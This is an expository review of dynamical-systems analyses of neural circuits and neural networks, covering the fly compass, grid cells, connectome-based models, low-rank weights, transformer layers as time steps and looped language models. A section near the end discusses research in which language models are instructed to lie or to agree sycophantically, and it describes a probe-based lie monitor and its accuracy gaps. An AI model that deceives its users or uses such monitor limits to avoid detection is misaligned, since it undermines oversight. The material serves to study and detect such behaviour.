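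An error of 1% in J_E is tolerable for a few seconds, but an error of 25% leaves a compass with six usable headings. The range of acceptable J_E around a given correct value grows in proportion to the number of neurons in the ring, and so does resistance to noise. The same sensitivity to error turns exact line attractors in trained networks into slowly drifting ones.

It is unclear whether the fly relies on such fine tuning. Its compass drifted less than the model predicted, and Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of individual neurons, which their model omits, may help limit the drift. They recorded only flies with fixed heads, so the accuracy of the compass during free movement is unknown.

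### Networks trained to track heading

Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, tested whether training alone would produce a similar circuit. They trained a network of 100 units to output the sine and cosine of the current heading, given the starting heading and then the turning speed at every step. The initial weights were random, and the only wiring rule was that no unit could connect to itself. Activity could not go below zero, and training penalised high activity.

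After training, 12 units were silent and the others resembled the fly's two populations. Compass units responded to heading but hardly to turning speed. They excited units with similar preferred headings and inhibited those with opposite ones. Shifter units responded to both heading and turning, and the clockwise ones excited compass units whose preferred headings were slightly clockwise of their own.

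The researchers also cut connections while the network was holding a constant heading.

| Outgoing connections cut | Effect |
|---|---|
| Compass units | the bump disappears, and a new one forms when the connections return |
| Clockwise shifters | the heading drifts anticlockwise |
| Anticlockwise shifters | the heading drifts clockwise |
| Both sets of shifters | the bump stays in place |

The two sets of shifters therefore push against each other even when the heading is constant. Cutting the clockwise shifters badly impaired the bump's rotation during clockwise turns. Inhibiting shift neurons in flies also impairs heading tracking, so the trained network resembles the fly circuit under at least one intervention.

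The trained network's wiring differs from the fly's in several ways. Shift neurons connect one-to-one to compass neurons in the fly, while each trained shifter excites many compass units. The trained shifters also inhibit the compass units behind the moving bump, which experiments had not found in the fly. A trained compass unit excites some units and inhibits others, whereas in the fly different cell types do each. With 88 active units, the network also avoids much of the precision problem of a small ring.

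The fly's compass also uses vision. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* notes that when visual cues conflict with the fly's own movement, the bump may follow only partly, jump or become unstable. The trained network received no visual input, so it provides no evidence of how a circuit should resolve such conflicts.

The result also depends on the training data, since training on slow turns produced more compass units and fast turns produced more shifters. Cueva and colleagues chose turning speeds roughly like those of rats and flies. They describe their comparisons of tuning and wiring as largely qualitative. Theorists had proposed this kind of circuit in the 1990s, and the trained network adds evidence that gradient descent can find it.

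### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells show how much such a result can depend on the setup. Each of these neurons in the mammalian entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar units in networks trained to work out their position. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino et al., 2018) found them in an LSTM trained on path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements. These findings alone do not establish that animals have grid cells because they need to path integrate.

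Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) disputed this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. They trained networks with many settings and found that networks could path integrate without developing grids. They argued that the grids came from particular design choices, such as the training target, rather than from the task. Researchers often train the network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells instead of coordinates, and whether grids appear can depend on the response shape they choose for those cells.

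A reply, *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, defended the networks with a theory of which design choices produce grids. The theory predicts that networks that break its conditions will not develop grids, so those failures would not be evidence against it. The reply makes the networks easier to understand, but it does not establish whether the brain meets the same conditions. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had not claimed that training can never produce grids, later obtained grid cells of several sizes with a different training objective in *Self-supervised learning of representations for space generates multi-modular grid cells* (2023).

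Grid-like units may not be specific to space. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found them in navigation networks under suitable training settings and in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They take this as evidence that grids are an effective code in general. The feedforward result also weakens the inference from grid-like units to path integration, since a feedforward network has no state in which to add up movements.

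The 2026 review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* takes a middle position. It warns that a signal in a trained network may come from any of the choices of architecture, training or regularisation, which are hard to test exhaustively, but it finds common themes across many models. The review argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for position that also supports path integration, although cells that fire at random sets of places encode position alone more efficiently. This argument relies on a mathematical comparison of codes rather than a resemblance found in one network, so the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues applies less to it.

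A study that reports brain-like units should therefore also report how many trained networks lacked them and which settings made them disappear. One part of the criticism applies less to the heading networks, because their targets were only a sine and a cosine, with no bump. But their non-negative activity and activity penalty were still design choices.

### How far wiring determines activity

A connectome still leaves much unknown. Suppose it shows that a neuron makes ten synapses onto itself, each of unknown strength s, and that the neuron's activity follows

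τ dx/dt = −x + 10 s x

If s is 0.09, the activity fades with a time constant of 10τ; if s is 0.1, it persists; and if s is 0.11, it grows. The same wiring diagram is therefore compatible with forgetting, memory and instability. The time constant τ is usually unknown as well.

Lappalainen and colleagues filled in such unknowns by training their fly model on a task. They took the connections between neurons and the number of synapses in each from the connectome, and the sign of each connection from data on neurotransmitters and receptors. Neurons of the same type shared a time constant and resting voltage, and all connections from one type to another shared a strength per synapse. This left 734 parameters to learn instead of more than a million.

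The fly model was trained to estimate motion in video, without using any recordings of neural activity. A second network turned the model's activity into motion estimates, but it received activity from only one moment at a time, so the fly model itself had to compare past and present images. Of 50 trained versions, the ten that did the task best were compared with published recordings from 26 studies.

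Together, the ten models correctly predicted whether a cell type responds more strongly to brightening or to darkening for all 32 types for which experiments had established the answer. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's known motion detectors, respond selectively to the direction of motion, while the cells that provide their input do not. Local wiring alone would not have been enough to predict this selectivity. The researchers estimated that 19 cell types have the lopsided inputs that direction selectivity requires, but the models predicted it in only 12 of them.

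Both the detailed wiring and the training on the task contributed to the model's predictions. With the full connectome but random values for the unknown parameters, the model still predicted light preferences well but predicted direction selectivity badly. When it was trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, rather than between individual neurons, it predicted activity poorly. The approach also benefited from a circuit whose task is well understood, which is not the case for much of the brain.

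Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the problem more generally in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. The preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes a "teacher" network that represents the brain and a "student" network that has the same connectome but different neuron and synapse properties. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that a connectome often does not determine the dynamics, even for networks that perform a specific task. This is another form of the solution degeneracy seen in networks with unconstrained weights.

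In a 2024 talk for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, Beiran reported that recording a small subset of neurons could make the student's dynamics agree with the teacher's, and that the theory can be used to rank which neurons to record first. In the two-unit memory, for example, if the wiring diagram shows that unit 1 only copies unit 2, a recording of unit 1 also reveals how fast the memory in unit 2 fades.

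In these results, connectomes and recordings complement each other, but the student and teacher networks share an exactly known wiring diagram and the same kind of simplified neuron. Errors in a real connectome, or signals it does not capture, could leave more uncertainty than the theory predicts.

### A controller built on the fly's brain

A connectome can also serve as the architecture of an agent. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the wiring of an entire adult fly brain to control a simulated fly's body. Each neuron carries 32 numbers. At every step, the controller:

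1. compresses the body's sensor readings and sends the result to all the sensory neurons,
2. passes activity between neurons through fixed weights, equal to the number of excitatory synapses minus the number of inhibitory ones,
3. updates each neuron with a shared learned function and a few learned numbers specific to that neuron, and
4. converts the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

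The controller first learned to imitate a conventional feedforward controller and then improved through reinforcement learning with PPO. It could start walking, walk straight and turn, and a separately trained version could fly. The simulated fly walked with the alternating tripod gait of real flies, but the demonstrations it learned from already contained realistic walking, so the gait is weak evidence about the wiring.

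The comparisons with other wiring are more informative. One control shuffled the connections while keeping each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing partners, and another connected the same number of neurons at random. The table shows the average error in the body's orientation, in degrees.

| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
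| Fly wiring with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Shuffled wiring, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random wiring, all connections equal | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Feedforward network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues compare the top row with the controls and conclude that the connectome's advantage grows with difficulty. But the shuffled and random versions lacked synapse counts and signs, so the second row is the fair comparison. In that row, the fly wiring beats the shuffled wiring by 2.9 degrees in slow straight walking and by 2.6 degrees in the sharpest turn. The pattern of connections helps in every condition, but its advantage does not grow with difficulty. The additional benefit in sharp turns comes from the counts and signs, which could also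 have been added to a shuffled network.

Shuffling also destroys many features at once, including cell types, left-right symmetry, and the routes from sensory to output neurons. A control that preserved the connections between cell types but shuffled the individual partners would show how much the finer wiring matters.

Groups of neurons in the trained controller had distinct patterns of activity during different phases of walking, but those in the randomly wired controller did not. The researchers did not compare the predicted activity with recordings cell by cell, as was done for the visual model. The simulated sensory neurons all receive the same compressed signal, whereas real ones respond to particular parts of the body or the visual field. The controller is therefore better evidence that fly wiring is a useful starting point for learning than that the simulated neurons do what real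 ones do.

### Rank and low-dimensional activity

Trained networks are often easy to describe because a few patterns dominate their weights. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Singular value decomposition finds such a sum and orders its terms by strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, called a mode, multiplies the activity's component along vᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much activity along uᵢ. Keeping only the first k modes gives a rank-k approximation.

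The connection matrix in the model of the fly's compass has low rank. Because cos(θⱼ − θₖ) equals cos θⱼ cos θₖ + sin θⱼ sin θₖ, the matrix is the sum of three rank-one matrices, however many neurons the ring has. By contrast, if N shift neurons excite compass neurons one-to-one, the matrix of those connections has rank N. The fly's wiring can therefore have a much higher rank than the corresponding connections would have in a simplified model or in a trained network with broad connections.

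Low-dimensional activity does not imply low-rank wiring. In the ring of ten units, where each unit copies its value to the next, the weight matrix has full rank, and all ten singular values are 1. Yet if the activity starts as one cycle of a cosine around the ring, it stays in a single plane and rotates by 36 degrees per step. A rank-two network can produce exactly the same activity. If the activity is pushed out of the plane, the out-of-plane part keeps circulating in the ring but disappears after one step in the rank-two network.

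In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) looked for a function of the weaker modes. Their agents had to stop in a reward zone on a track, and no cue marked the zone on half the trials. The distance covered in each step varied randomly, so the agents had to add up their speed. The main example was a network of 512 units trained with PPO.

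The first two principal components traced a loop that represented position, and the agent used it. The agent never stopped when the researchers held these components at values for places far from the reward, and it stopped all along the track when they held them at values for the reward zone. Components that explained more variance were not always more important. The sixth explained only 4.1% of the variance, yet fixing it at zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%.

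A singular value decomposition of the weights gave a similar result. The first two singular values were on average about five times the mean of the others, and their modes closely matched the first two principal components. With only five modes, the agent still earned more than 75% of the reward at its usual speeds, but it needed at least 224 modes to exceed 99%. At half the usual speed, networks with 128 modes earned no reward on uncued trials.

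To find out what the weaker modes do, Hawes and Nolan changed the speed for a single step. This caused an error in the network's position estimate, which the full network corrected on the next step. When they reduced the network to two modes just before the correction, the error remained. Removing the connections from the weaker modes to either of the first two reduced the reward on uncued trials to zero, while removing connections in the opposite direction had little effect. They describe the weaker modes as a "scaffold" that keeps a low-rank core accurate.

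A maze task gave similar results. With 64 modes the agent earned the full reward, so measuring reward alone would not have revealed that its representation of position was less accurate and its routes were less efficient.

These tests remove modes from a trained network without retraining it. They show that these networks depend on their weaker modes, but a network trained with low rank might learn to correct errors in another way. Training low-rank networks and testing them at unfamiliar speeds would settle whether the task itself requires high rank. Training also starts from random, high-rank weights, so part of the scaffold may be initial weights that the rest of the network learned to use.

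A linear analysis in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests that the fly brain's dynamics are best described by small, largely independent groups of neurons. Each independent group adds at least one to the rank of the connectivity matrix, so hundreds of groups would give a rank in the hundreds. A recording during one simple task might still show activity in only a few dimensions, because the task uses only a few of the groups. A low-rank model fitted to that recording could reproduce the activity well and still fail when the animal moves at a new speed or an experimenter stimulates other neurons.

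## Treating transformer layers as time steps

Transformers, which underlie most large language models, have no hidden state that a repeated rule carries from one step to the next. Each token instead passes through a stack of layers. To apply the methods of the earlier sections, researchers follow one token up the stack and treat depth as time. The moving point is the token's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to:

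x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

Here ℓ is the layer number and f_ℓ is the function that layer ℓ computes. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small feedforward network that works on each token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

### A different rule at every layer

The subscript on f matters because every layer has its own weights. Suppose one layer turns a number x into 0.5x + 1 and the next turns it into 0.5x + 3. The first has a stable fixed point at 2 and the second has one at 6, but the state cannot rest at either. For example, the first layer leaves 2 unchanged, but the next moves it to 4. The term "limit cycle" also no longer strictly applies, because a state that returns to an earlier position is then updated by a different rule. *Analogies between Transformer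 Layers and Power Method* (2026) notes that the system becomes time-invariant if all the layers have identical weights. Looped language models are closer to time-invariant because they reuse a block of layers.

A transformer also has few steps. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers, so attractors and Lyapunov exponents, which describe long-run behaviour, need finite-time versions. Attention also reads the other tokens, so one token's vector is only part of the state, and two tokens with the same vector at the same layer can diverge in later layers.

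A single repeated rule might still be a good approximation. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using 100 exam questions from each of 57 subjects. The study fitted one linear map for each subject and used it across all the layers. Given the true state at one layer, the map predicted the next state with an R² of about 0.99 in the interior of the network. It did worse at the last layer (0.73) and failed at the first (−0.04).

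Much of that success comes from the state changing little between layers. On five of the subjects, the map had an average relative error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change, so the shared rule removed only about 22% of that error. Theoretical results that assume a repeated rule may not carry over to real models. *Multi-Headed Transformer Architectures as Time-dependent Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) cites numerical evidence that weights that change with depth can prevent the token clustering predicted by such theories.

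### Three meanings of rotation

Studies of transformers use "rotation" for three things that need not occur together.

Almost any update changes a vector's direction, including one whose matrix has only real eigenvalues. Adding (0, 1) to (1, 0) gives (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. The matrix [2, 0; 0, 1], whose eigenvalues are both real, moves (1, 1) to (2, 1), a turn of about 18 degrees.

A layer's Jacobian can have complex eigenvalues, which means it rotates small displacements in some plane. The plane or direction of rotation can differ from layer to layer. If one layer rotates a displacement by 20 degrees and the next rotates it back, the rotations cancel even though both Jacobians have complex eigenvalues.

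Finally, a state can repeatedly follow the same orbit. Evidence for this has to show the state returning to where it was. Even then, an orbit across layers with different weights would not be a limit cycle.

### Paths through Llama 3.1

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They took a snapshot before each layer's attention block and another before its MLP, giving 64 per passage. They call each of the stream's 4,096 coordinates a unit.

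Most units kept similar values from one snapshot to the next. The correlations across passages were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. The researchers found this surprising because single coordinates of the residual stream have no privileged meaning. But each layer adds to a unit's existing value, so some continuity is inevitable. Even if an update is independent of the unit's current value and has 56% as much variance, the correlation is still 0.8.

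They then plotted each unit's activation against its rate of change across snapshots and counted how many full turns the path's direction made. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They liken these paths to unstable periodic orbits.

However, a plot of a value against its rate of change tends to run clockwise, as in the earlier example of a joint's angle and velocity, even when the data are random. Suppose a unit follows a random walk, with an independent step between snapshots, and its rate of change at each snapshot is the average of the steps just before and just after. Its direction of travel on the plot then turns by an average of √2/8 of a circle, or about 64 degrees, per snapshot. A path of 64 snapshots has 62 such turns, which add up to about 11 full circles on average (62 × √2/8).

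The observed 10.74 is therefore close to the value expected if each layer just added a random number to the unit. Shuffling removes the link between a unit's rate of change and its next movement, which would explain why the control scored near zero. The shuffle shows that layer order matters, but not that the units follow orbits.

Fernando and Guitchounts reduced the whole residual stream to two dimensions with PCA and, separately, with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each state and then reconstruct it. Both methods showed the stream following a curved path through the layers. In the autoencoder's plane, the path straightened with depth and its steps grew longer. In later layers, fewer principal components explained the same share of the variance. The curve is weak evidence of a learned computation, since random walks also give smooth curves under PCA. An untrained model with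 the same architecture would be a better baseline, but they did not include one.

In a more direct perturbation test on one prompt, they replaced the state entering a layer with a point from a grid in the plane of the first two principal components, then followed the next 12 snapshots. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state recovered fairly well towards its usual path. After replacements at layer 0, it often ended up far away, and replacements at layer 31 gave even worse results.

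Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model corrects errors, with attractor-like dynamics in its lower layers, although recovery was best in the middle layers. Each replacement also set the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values, so the perturbed states were identical outside the plane, which could have helped them converge. Small perturbations that leave the other dimensions unchanged would be a better test of stability, and the researchers acknowledge that their large perturbations may not be realistic.

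### Jacobians in three models

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (May 2026), the same researchers, Fernando and Guitchounts, studied the layers' Jacobians in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. For OLMo, they also used two earlier checkpoints. One was the random weights before training, which gave them the missing baseline.

They calculated each layer's exact Jacobian for 1,000 passages, averaged these matrices and took the eigenvalues of the average. The average can have eigenvalues that no single passage's Jacobian has. They also ran each token through the layer alone, so it could attend only to itself. The Jacobians therefore describe how a layer changes one vector, but not how a change in that vector alters what the token receives from the others through attention.

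In every model and layer, about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers send information through coupled rotations at every depth.

### How many complex pairs chance would give

A random matrix of this size also has almost entirely complex eigenvalues. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1994), in *How many eigenvalues of a random matrix are real?*, proved that an n × n matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average when n is large. For Llama and OLMo, n is 4,096, so

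√(2 × 4,096/π) ≈ 51

About 51 eigenvalues would be real and the other 98.8% complex. For Gemma's 2,560-dimensional residual stream, about 40 would be real and the other 98.4% complex. The residual connection doesn't change these numbers, because adding the identity matrix shifts every eigenvalue by 1. The result doesn't depend on normally distributed entries either. *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same limit for matrices whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

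Trained Jacobians are not random matrices, and partial symmetry makes more eigenvalues real. For normally distributed entries, *Moderate-to-large deviation asymptotics for real eigenvalues of the elliptic Ginibre matrices* (2025) finds that a correlation of τ between entries mirrored across the diagonal multiplies the number of real eigenvalues by √((1+τ)/(1−τ)). A correlation of 0.5 gives about 88 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so 97.8% are still complex. Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves about 95% complex.

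The observed 98% is therefore not evidence that training created rotations. It leaves about 82 real eigenvalues in Llama, slightly more than a matrix of independent random entries would have. Fernando and Guitchounts do not report the share for untrained OLMo, which would be the natural comparison.

The share of complex eigenvalues also doesn't measure how much they rotate displacements. An eigenvalue counted as complex if its imaginary part exceeded one millionth, so a pair such as 1 ± 0.001i counts even though it rotates a displacement by less than 0.06 degrees. The positions of the eigenvalues are more informative. In untrained OLMo, they clustered tightly around 1 in every layer after the first, and training spread them out. The trained layers therefore stretch and rotate displacements more than the untrained ones, although larger random weights could also spread the eigenvalues.

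### What training changes

Fernando and Guitchounts also measured how much the directions each layer reads from overlap with those it writes to. They took the 64 input directions that the average Jacobian stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The "self-alignment" score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it averaged 0.07 in the early layers, 0.30 in the middle layers and 0.56 in the late layers.

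Low self-alignment is better understood as non-normality, which allows a disturbance to grow before it decays, than as rotation. They describe the change as a shift from rotation towards symmetry, but the score does not measure rotation. A matrix that rotates perpendicular planes and stretches each by a different amount can score 1, because each of those planes maps to itself. The shear in the section on jPCA would score 0 on its leading direction, even though it has no complex eigenvalues.

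The symmetry of the late layers comes largely from the residual connection. When the researchers subtracted the identity matrix from Llama's Jacobians, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. The layers' own computations remained non-normal but became smaller relative to the identity.

The product of the Jacobians describes how a small change at the input affects the output of the whole stack. Its effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of its squared singular values, scaled to sum to 1. This was 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma, so a few directions dominated the response.

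Effective rank can be much lower than the number of directions that survive. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an effective rank of about 20, but all 100 directions survive. The paper's claim that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions survive is therefore too strong. The product also leaves out attention between tokens.

The comparison with untrained OLMo separates effects of training from effects of architecture:

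| Measurement in OLMo | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-alignment, early layers | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Self-alignment, middle layers | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Self-alignment, late layers | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Effective rank of the full product | 326 | 42 |
| Overlap between one layer's leading outputs and the next layer's leading inputs | 0.016 | 0.032 |

This comparison supports training as the source of the bottleneck and of the greater non-normality in the early and middle layers. But the late layers were already nearly symmetric before training, and adjacent layers were already almost unaligned. Effective rank falls from 326 in the untrained model to 42 in the trained one, which is about eightfold rather than the two orders of magnitude the paper describes, though the untrained figure may be too low because the calculation kept at most 512 directions.

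The researchers then tested whether non-normality causes the bottleneck. They used a Schur decomposition, which splits a matrix into its eigenvalues and a remainder that holds all the non-normality. They removed or doubled the remainder at every layer, keeping the eigenvalues the same, and recalculated the effective rank:

| Model | Non-normal part removed | As trained | Non-normal part doubled |
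|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 314 | 56 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same overall size raised the effective rank to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo, so the effective rank depends on the structure that part learned in training, not just on its size. But Llama and Gemma still had low effective ranks when the non-normal part was removed, so non-normality explains only part of their bottleneck. All these tests used the linear approximation, so they don't show how the changes would affect the text the models produce.

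### Directions that turn during lying

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) measured how a direction turns instead of measuring eigenvalues. The researchers asked language models whether statements were true, after instructing them either to be honest or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the average residual stream for false statements from the average for true ones, separately for the honest and lying conditions. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two resulting "factuality directions".

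In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were nearly parallel once true and false statements had separated. They began to diverge at about layer 9, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues scored this change as the largest drop in the cosine between the two directions from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The score is 2 if parallel directions become exactly opposite and 1 if they become only perpendicular. Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

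They ran the same analysis on sycophancy, where the model had to agree with a user's wrong opinion, and on a spatial task, where it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from the viewpoint of one of two people facing each other. They used hallucination as a negative control, comparing questions the model reliably got right with ones it reliably got wrong. To test significance, they shuffled the true and false labels 10,000 times.

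| Task | Average rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 1.16 | 0.63 |
| Hallucination | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The score separates lying and the spatial task from hallucination, but it does not detect deception, because the spatial task involves none. The sycophancy result is no better than for shuffled labels, although the main text reports the same rotation for sycophancy as for lying. Hallucination passes the significance test that sycophancy fails. Yang and colleagues argue that hallucination has no single well-defined factuality direction, which also makes it a poor control for a score based on such directions. Prompts that failed to make the model lie still had an average score of 1.03, though there were only six.

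A simpler explanation for the turning is that late layers represent the answer the model is about to give. Let F be the direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and A the direction that distinguishes the answer "True" from the answer "False". An honest model answers "True" to true statements, so the measured difference is F + aA, where a is the strength of the answer signal. A lying model gives the opposite answers, so the difference is F − aA. If F and A are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between these differences is

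(1 − a²)/(1 + a²)

It is 1 when a = 0, falls to 0 when a = 1 and reaches −0.6 when a = 2. The measured direction appears to rotate even though neither F nor A rotates. The spatial task also fits this account, because changing the viewpoint swaps "left" and "right". One could test the account by asking the model to answer honestly in a code where "False" means true. If the factuality direction still reversed, the reversal would not require lying.

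Yang and colleagues also looked for a causal link by copying the average activity of selected attention heads, the separate units of a layer's attention, from lying runs into honest ones. Copying the activity of a handful of middle-layer heads shifted both the answer and the factuality direction, while using the same number of random heads had almost no effect. As the researchers acknowledge, this suggests a common cause but does not show that rotation produces the lie. The answer-signal account predicts the same result, because heads that change the answer would also change A's contribution.

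Rotation had no special role, but a classifier that used each individual trial's path along three chosen directions distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77% on instructions the classifier had not seen in training, and to 68% on role-play in which a model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to lie.

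The classifier received the positions along each path as well as the changes between them. Including the positions may matter, because *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory of LLMs* (2026) reports that layer-to-layer movement alone does not determine what a model is computing. A monitor that kept only the amount of turning could discard the information that best separates a lie from an honest answer.

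## Looped language models and long conversations

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a looped language model applies the same block of layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. Each pass starts from the state that the last pass produced:

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1))

Here, s is the looped state, R is the block, and e is an encoding of the text so far. Because e stays the same on every pass, R acts like a recurrent network's update rule under constant input. Fixed points, Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents therefore have their usual meanings.

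As in an ordinary transformer, one token's vector is only part of the state, so if an earlier token's vector keeps changing, it can keep a later token's vector changing too.

### Paths that settle, drift or orbit

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Two ordinary layers turn the text into e, a block of four layers loops, and two more layers predict the next token. With 32 passes through the block, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

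The looped state starts as random noise. Training also varies the number of passes at random, averaging about 32 but occasionally going much higher, so the model has to predict well wherever the loop stops. Errors are backpropagated through only the last eight passes, and the training objective doesn't directly reward the state for settling.

The block receives e again on every pass. Otherwise, a loop that always converged to the same state would give the same answer for every text.

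Geiping and colleagues applied PCA to the paths of all the tokens in a sequence and plotted the first six components for a few tokens. Many tokens settled at a fixed point. The token "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette followed an orbit visible in all three pairs of components. The token "wrong" in another question drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern the researchers call a "slider". They suggest that sliders could count passes, and that orbits could serve a purpose similar to that of the periodic patterns found in ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic.

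Tokens followed the same kinds of path when the loop was restarted from different random states, so the patterns depend on the text rather than the initial noise. But a few selected examples cannot show how common each pattern is.

### How often the state keeps moving

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted the patterns. They ran the loop 128 times and calculated the cosine similarity between the state after each pass and the final state. This uses the full vector, so PCA cannot create the result. A program then labelled each token:

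1. It is a fixed point if at least 90% of the similarities are 0.95 or higher.
2. If not, the program subtracts any straight-line trend and looks for a repeating wave. The token is an orbit if the wave swings by at least 0.05 and completes at least two cycles.
3. If neither label fits, the token is a slider if the trend rises by more than 0.05 over the run.
4. Anything else is unknown.

They applied this to every token in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The table shows Huginn's results with different text placed before the question.

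| Text before the question | Tokens that did not settle | Tokens that orbited | Questions with an orbiting token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 0.13% | 2.50% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.23% |
| Nothing | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.53% |
| Short maths instruction | 0.01% | below 0.01% | 0.38% |

The long description, which Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of orbits, made unsettled tokens about seven times as common as they were with no added text. Padding had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase. In a second model, an ordinary Llama converted to use a loop, the share of unsettled tokens rounded to zero in every condition. The published orbits are therefore unusual cases.

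Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by looking at the trajectories, and warn that the exact percentages depend on that choice. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, so a state that keeps circling within 18 degrees of its final position counts as settled. Large orbits are therefore rare in these results, but smaller ones could be common. Even rare orbits could matter if they occur at the number an answer depends on.

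### Inside the loop

The state can keep changing from layer to layer even after the loop as a whole has settled. In the previous section's example, one layer turned a number x into 0.5x + 1 and the next turned it into 0.5x + 3. If these two layers keep alternating, the number settles into a repeating cycle of about 3.33 after the first layer and 4.67 after the second.

Blayney and colleagues prove in general that if the state stops changing from one full pass to the next, the state after each layer also stops changing from pass to pass. Plotted layer by layer, the settled state follows a closed path, but it is a fixed point of the repeated block, so the path is not evidence of a limit cycle in the loop.

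Huginn, the converted Llama and a third looped model, Parcae, all showed this behaviour. A fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, possibly in part because it does not receive e again on every pass. In randomly initialised models with 12 layers, every version was unstable without the repeated input. Including it stabilised most versions, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation layers.

They also tested the effect of stability by training small Parcae models that differed in ρ, the share of the old state carried directly into the next pass. Training used at most 16 passes. With ρ = 0.25, predictions stayed about as good when the model ran for more than 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse, much as Mamba-2's did on texts longer than its training sequences.

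The classifier gave less consistent results for individual layers, often labeling a token as orbiting or drifting at one layer and settled at another. If the vectors for all the tokens had truly stopped changing at one layer, they would have to stop at every layer, so the mixed labels must come from the classifier's tolerance or from other tokens that were still moving.

For the question with the largest orbit, Blayney and colleagues measured how each layer spread its attention over the text, and found that the pattern stayed very consistent from pass to pass. This suggests that the orbit had little effect on attention overall, but the measures average over all the heads in a layer and could miss a change that affected one important token.

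### Whether an orbit does any work

An orbit could carry information the model needs, for example by storing a quantity as a phase. It could also be a by-product of slow convergence to a fixed point, in which the state spirals inwards or, if the slowest mode has a negative eigenvalue, flips from side to side. A plot of the path can look similar in both cases.

*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) tests both possibilities in two small puzzle solvers, FPRM (7 million parameters) and HRM (27 million). Neither is a language model. This makes the experiment easier, because a Sudoku puzzle has one correct solution, so the researchers could search for a fixed point that represents it.

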